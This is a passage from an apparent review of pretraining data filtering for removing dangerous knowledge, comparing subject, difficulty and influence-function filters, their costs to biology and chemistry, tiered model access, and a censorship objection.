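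O'Brien and colleagues make a related distinction between knowledge and propensities, such as a tendency to write insults or comply with harmful requests. Models trained on text filtered for toxicity were sometimes easier to manipulate than models trained on unfiltered text. The researchers suggest that propensities don't depend on precise facts, so models don't learn them from a small set of documents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise concludes that filtering seems to work better for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. Reasoning is probably like a propensity in this respect, but nobody in these studies tried to filter it out.

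### Filtering by subject, difficulty or influence

Four invented tokens show how a filter based on subject differs from one based on difficulty.

| Token | Subject filter for medicine | Filter that drops hard tokens |
|---|---|---|
| The dose of an unfamiliar drug | Drops it | Drops it |
| The end of a disease's name, already mentioned | Drops it | Keeps it |
| The result of a step in an engineering calculation | Keeps it | Drops it |
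| A comma in a novel | Keeps it | Keeps it |

The two filters give the same result for the dose and the comma, but the difficulty filter also removes the engineering result, which a model could learn to calculate from. The difficulty filter also would not reliably catch dangerous facts, because a fact that appears on hundreds of pages becomes easy for the model to predict, and the filter would then keep it.

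What a developer really wants to remove is the text that most improves the dangerous ability, whatever its subject. Influence functions estimate this. Let g_t be the gradient of the loss on training token t, and G the gradient of the loss on the right answers to a set of dangerous questions. A small amount of extra training on the token lowers the second loss in proportion to

$$I_t = G^{\top} H^{-1} g_t$$

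where the matrix H corrects for how sharply the training loss curves in each direction. Difficulty mainly affects the size of g_t, while subject is a rough guide to whether g_t points in the same direction as G. A hard token in a poem can have a large gradient and almost no influence on questions about pathogens.

Rathi and Radford filter tokens partly because a 2023 study by Grosse and colleagues found that tokens in the same document can differ greatly in their influence on a model's output. But Rathi and Radford's classifier detects medical knowledge, which they call a proxy for influence. It can flag a medical token from which the model learns little, and miss a token in a chemistry text from which the model learns a lot.

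Chen and colleagues came closest to trying a different criterion. One of their six methods for finding harmful documents compared an ordinary model's loss with that of a "canary" model, which had either been trained on harmful text or given it in its prompt. They classified a document as harmful if the canary predicted it much better than the ordinary model did. Like excess loss, this method subtracts one model's loss from another's, but it uses the result to discard text instead of selecting it. The result measures similarity to harmful text more than difficulty.

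On synthetic test documents, the canary method did worse than the two best classifiers, and Chen and colleagues didn't use it to filter pretraining data. The ranking is weak evidence of how well the canary method would have filtered, because the top-ranked classifier, used as a second check on flagged documents, produced a model that did slightly *better* on harmful questions than one trained without filtering. Chen and colleagues left influence functions to later work, as did Rathi and Radford. None of the studies here trained matched models on text filtered by subject, difficulty and influence, so it is unknown which criterion reduces dangerous ability most relative to its drawbacks.

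### The cost to legitimate science

Filtering by difficulty would probably do the most damage to a model's useful knowledge. If one in 50 hard, technical tokens concerned weapons, dropping all the hard, technical tokens would remove 49 legitimate ones for each dangerous one. The lost tokens would include results of calculations, names of compounds and steps in proofs, which a model needs to become useful in science. Lin and colleagues found that dropping the hardest half of the tokens in mathematical text lowered test scores.

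Subject filters do less damage, but they mainly harm neighbouring fields. Chen and colleagues found that an overly strict weapons filter mostly harmed chemistry and biology. Every method Glarou and Jaggi tested raised the loss on biology answers much more than on general text. *Beyond Data Filtering* compared two filters meant to keep biology out of a model trained on Wikipedia. The mild one removed only biology articles, while the strict one also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and earth science, because these contain biological knowledge too. Roland and colleagues doubt that any method can cleanly separate a dangerous ability from a useful one that relies on the same knowledge. Making a vaccine, for example, requires much of the knowledge needed to make a biological weapon.

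A developer can reduce this drawback by giving different users different models. GRAM is meant to make this possible with one training run. The developer can leave the model's virology module on for a vaccine laboratory and switch it off for everyone else. O'Brien and colleagues suggest keeping the knowledge in a separate database that only trusted users' models can search, which relies on the filtered models' ability to use information in the prompt. Neither arrangement helps researchers who need the restricted knowledge in an open-weight model, because a developer can't release such a model to them without making it available to everyone.

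The choice of which subject to filter also raises a political objection. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) argues that governments or companies could use the same filters to remove historical events or unwelcome opinions. Keyword filters suit specific facts, while classifiers based on language models can also find abstract ideas and viewpoints. Other developers who train on filtered public datasets could reproduce the gaps in their own models without knowing it. The technical results strengthen this objection, because a filter that can keep a model from learning medicine could presumably also keep it from learning about a period of history.
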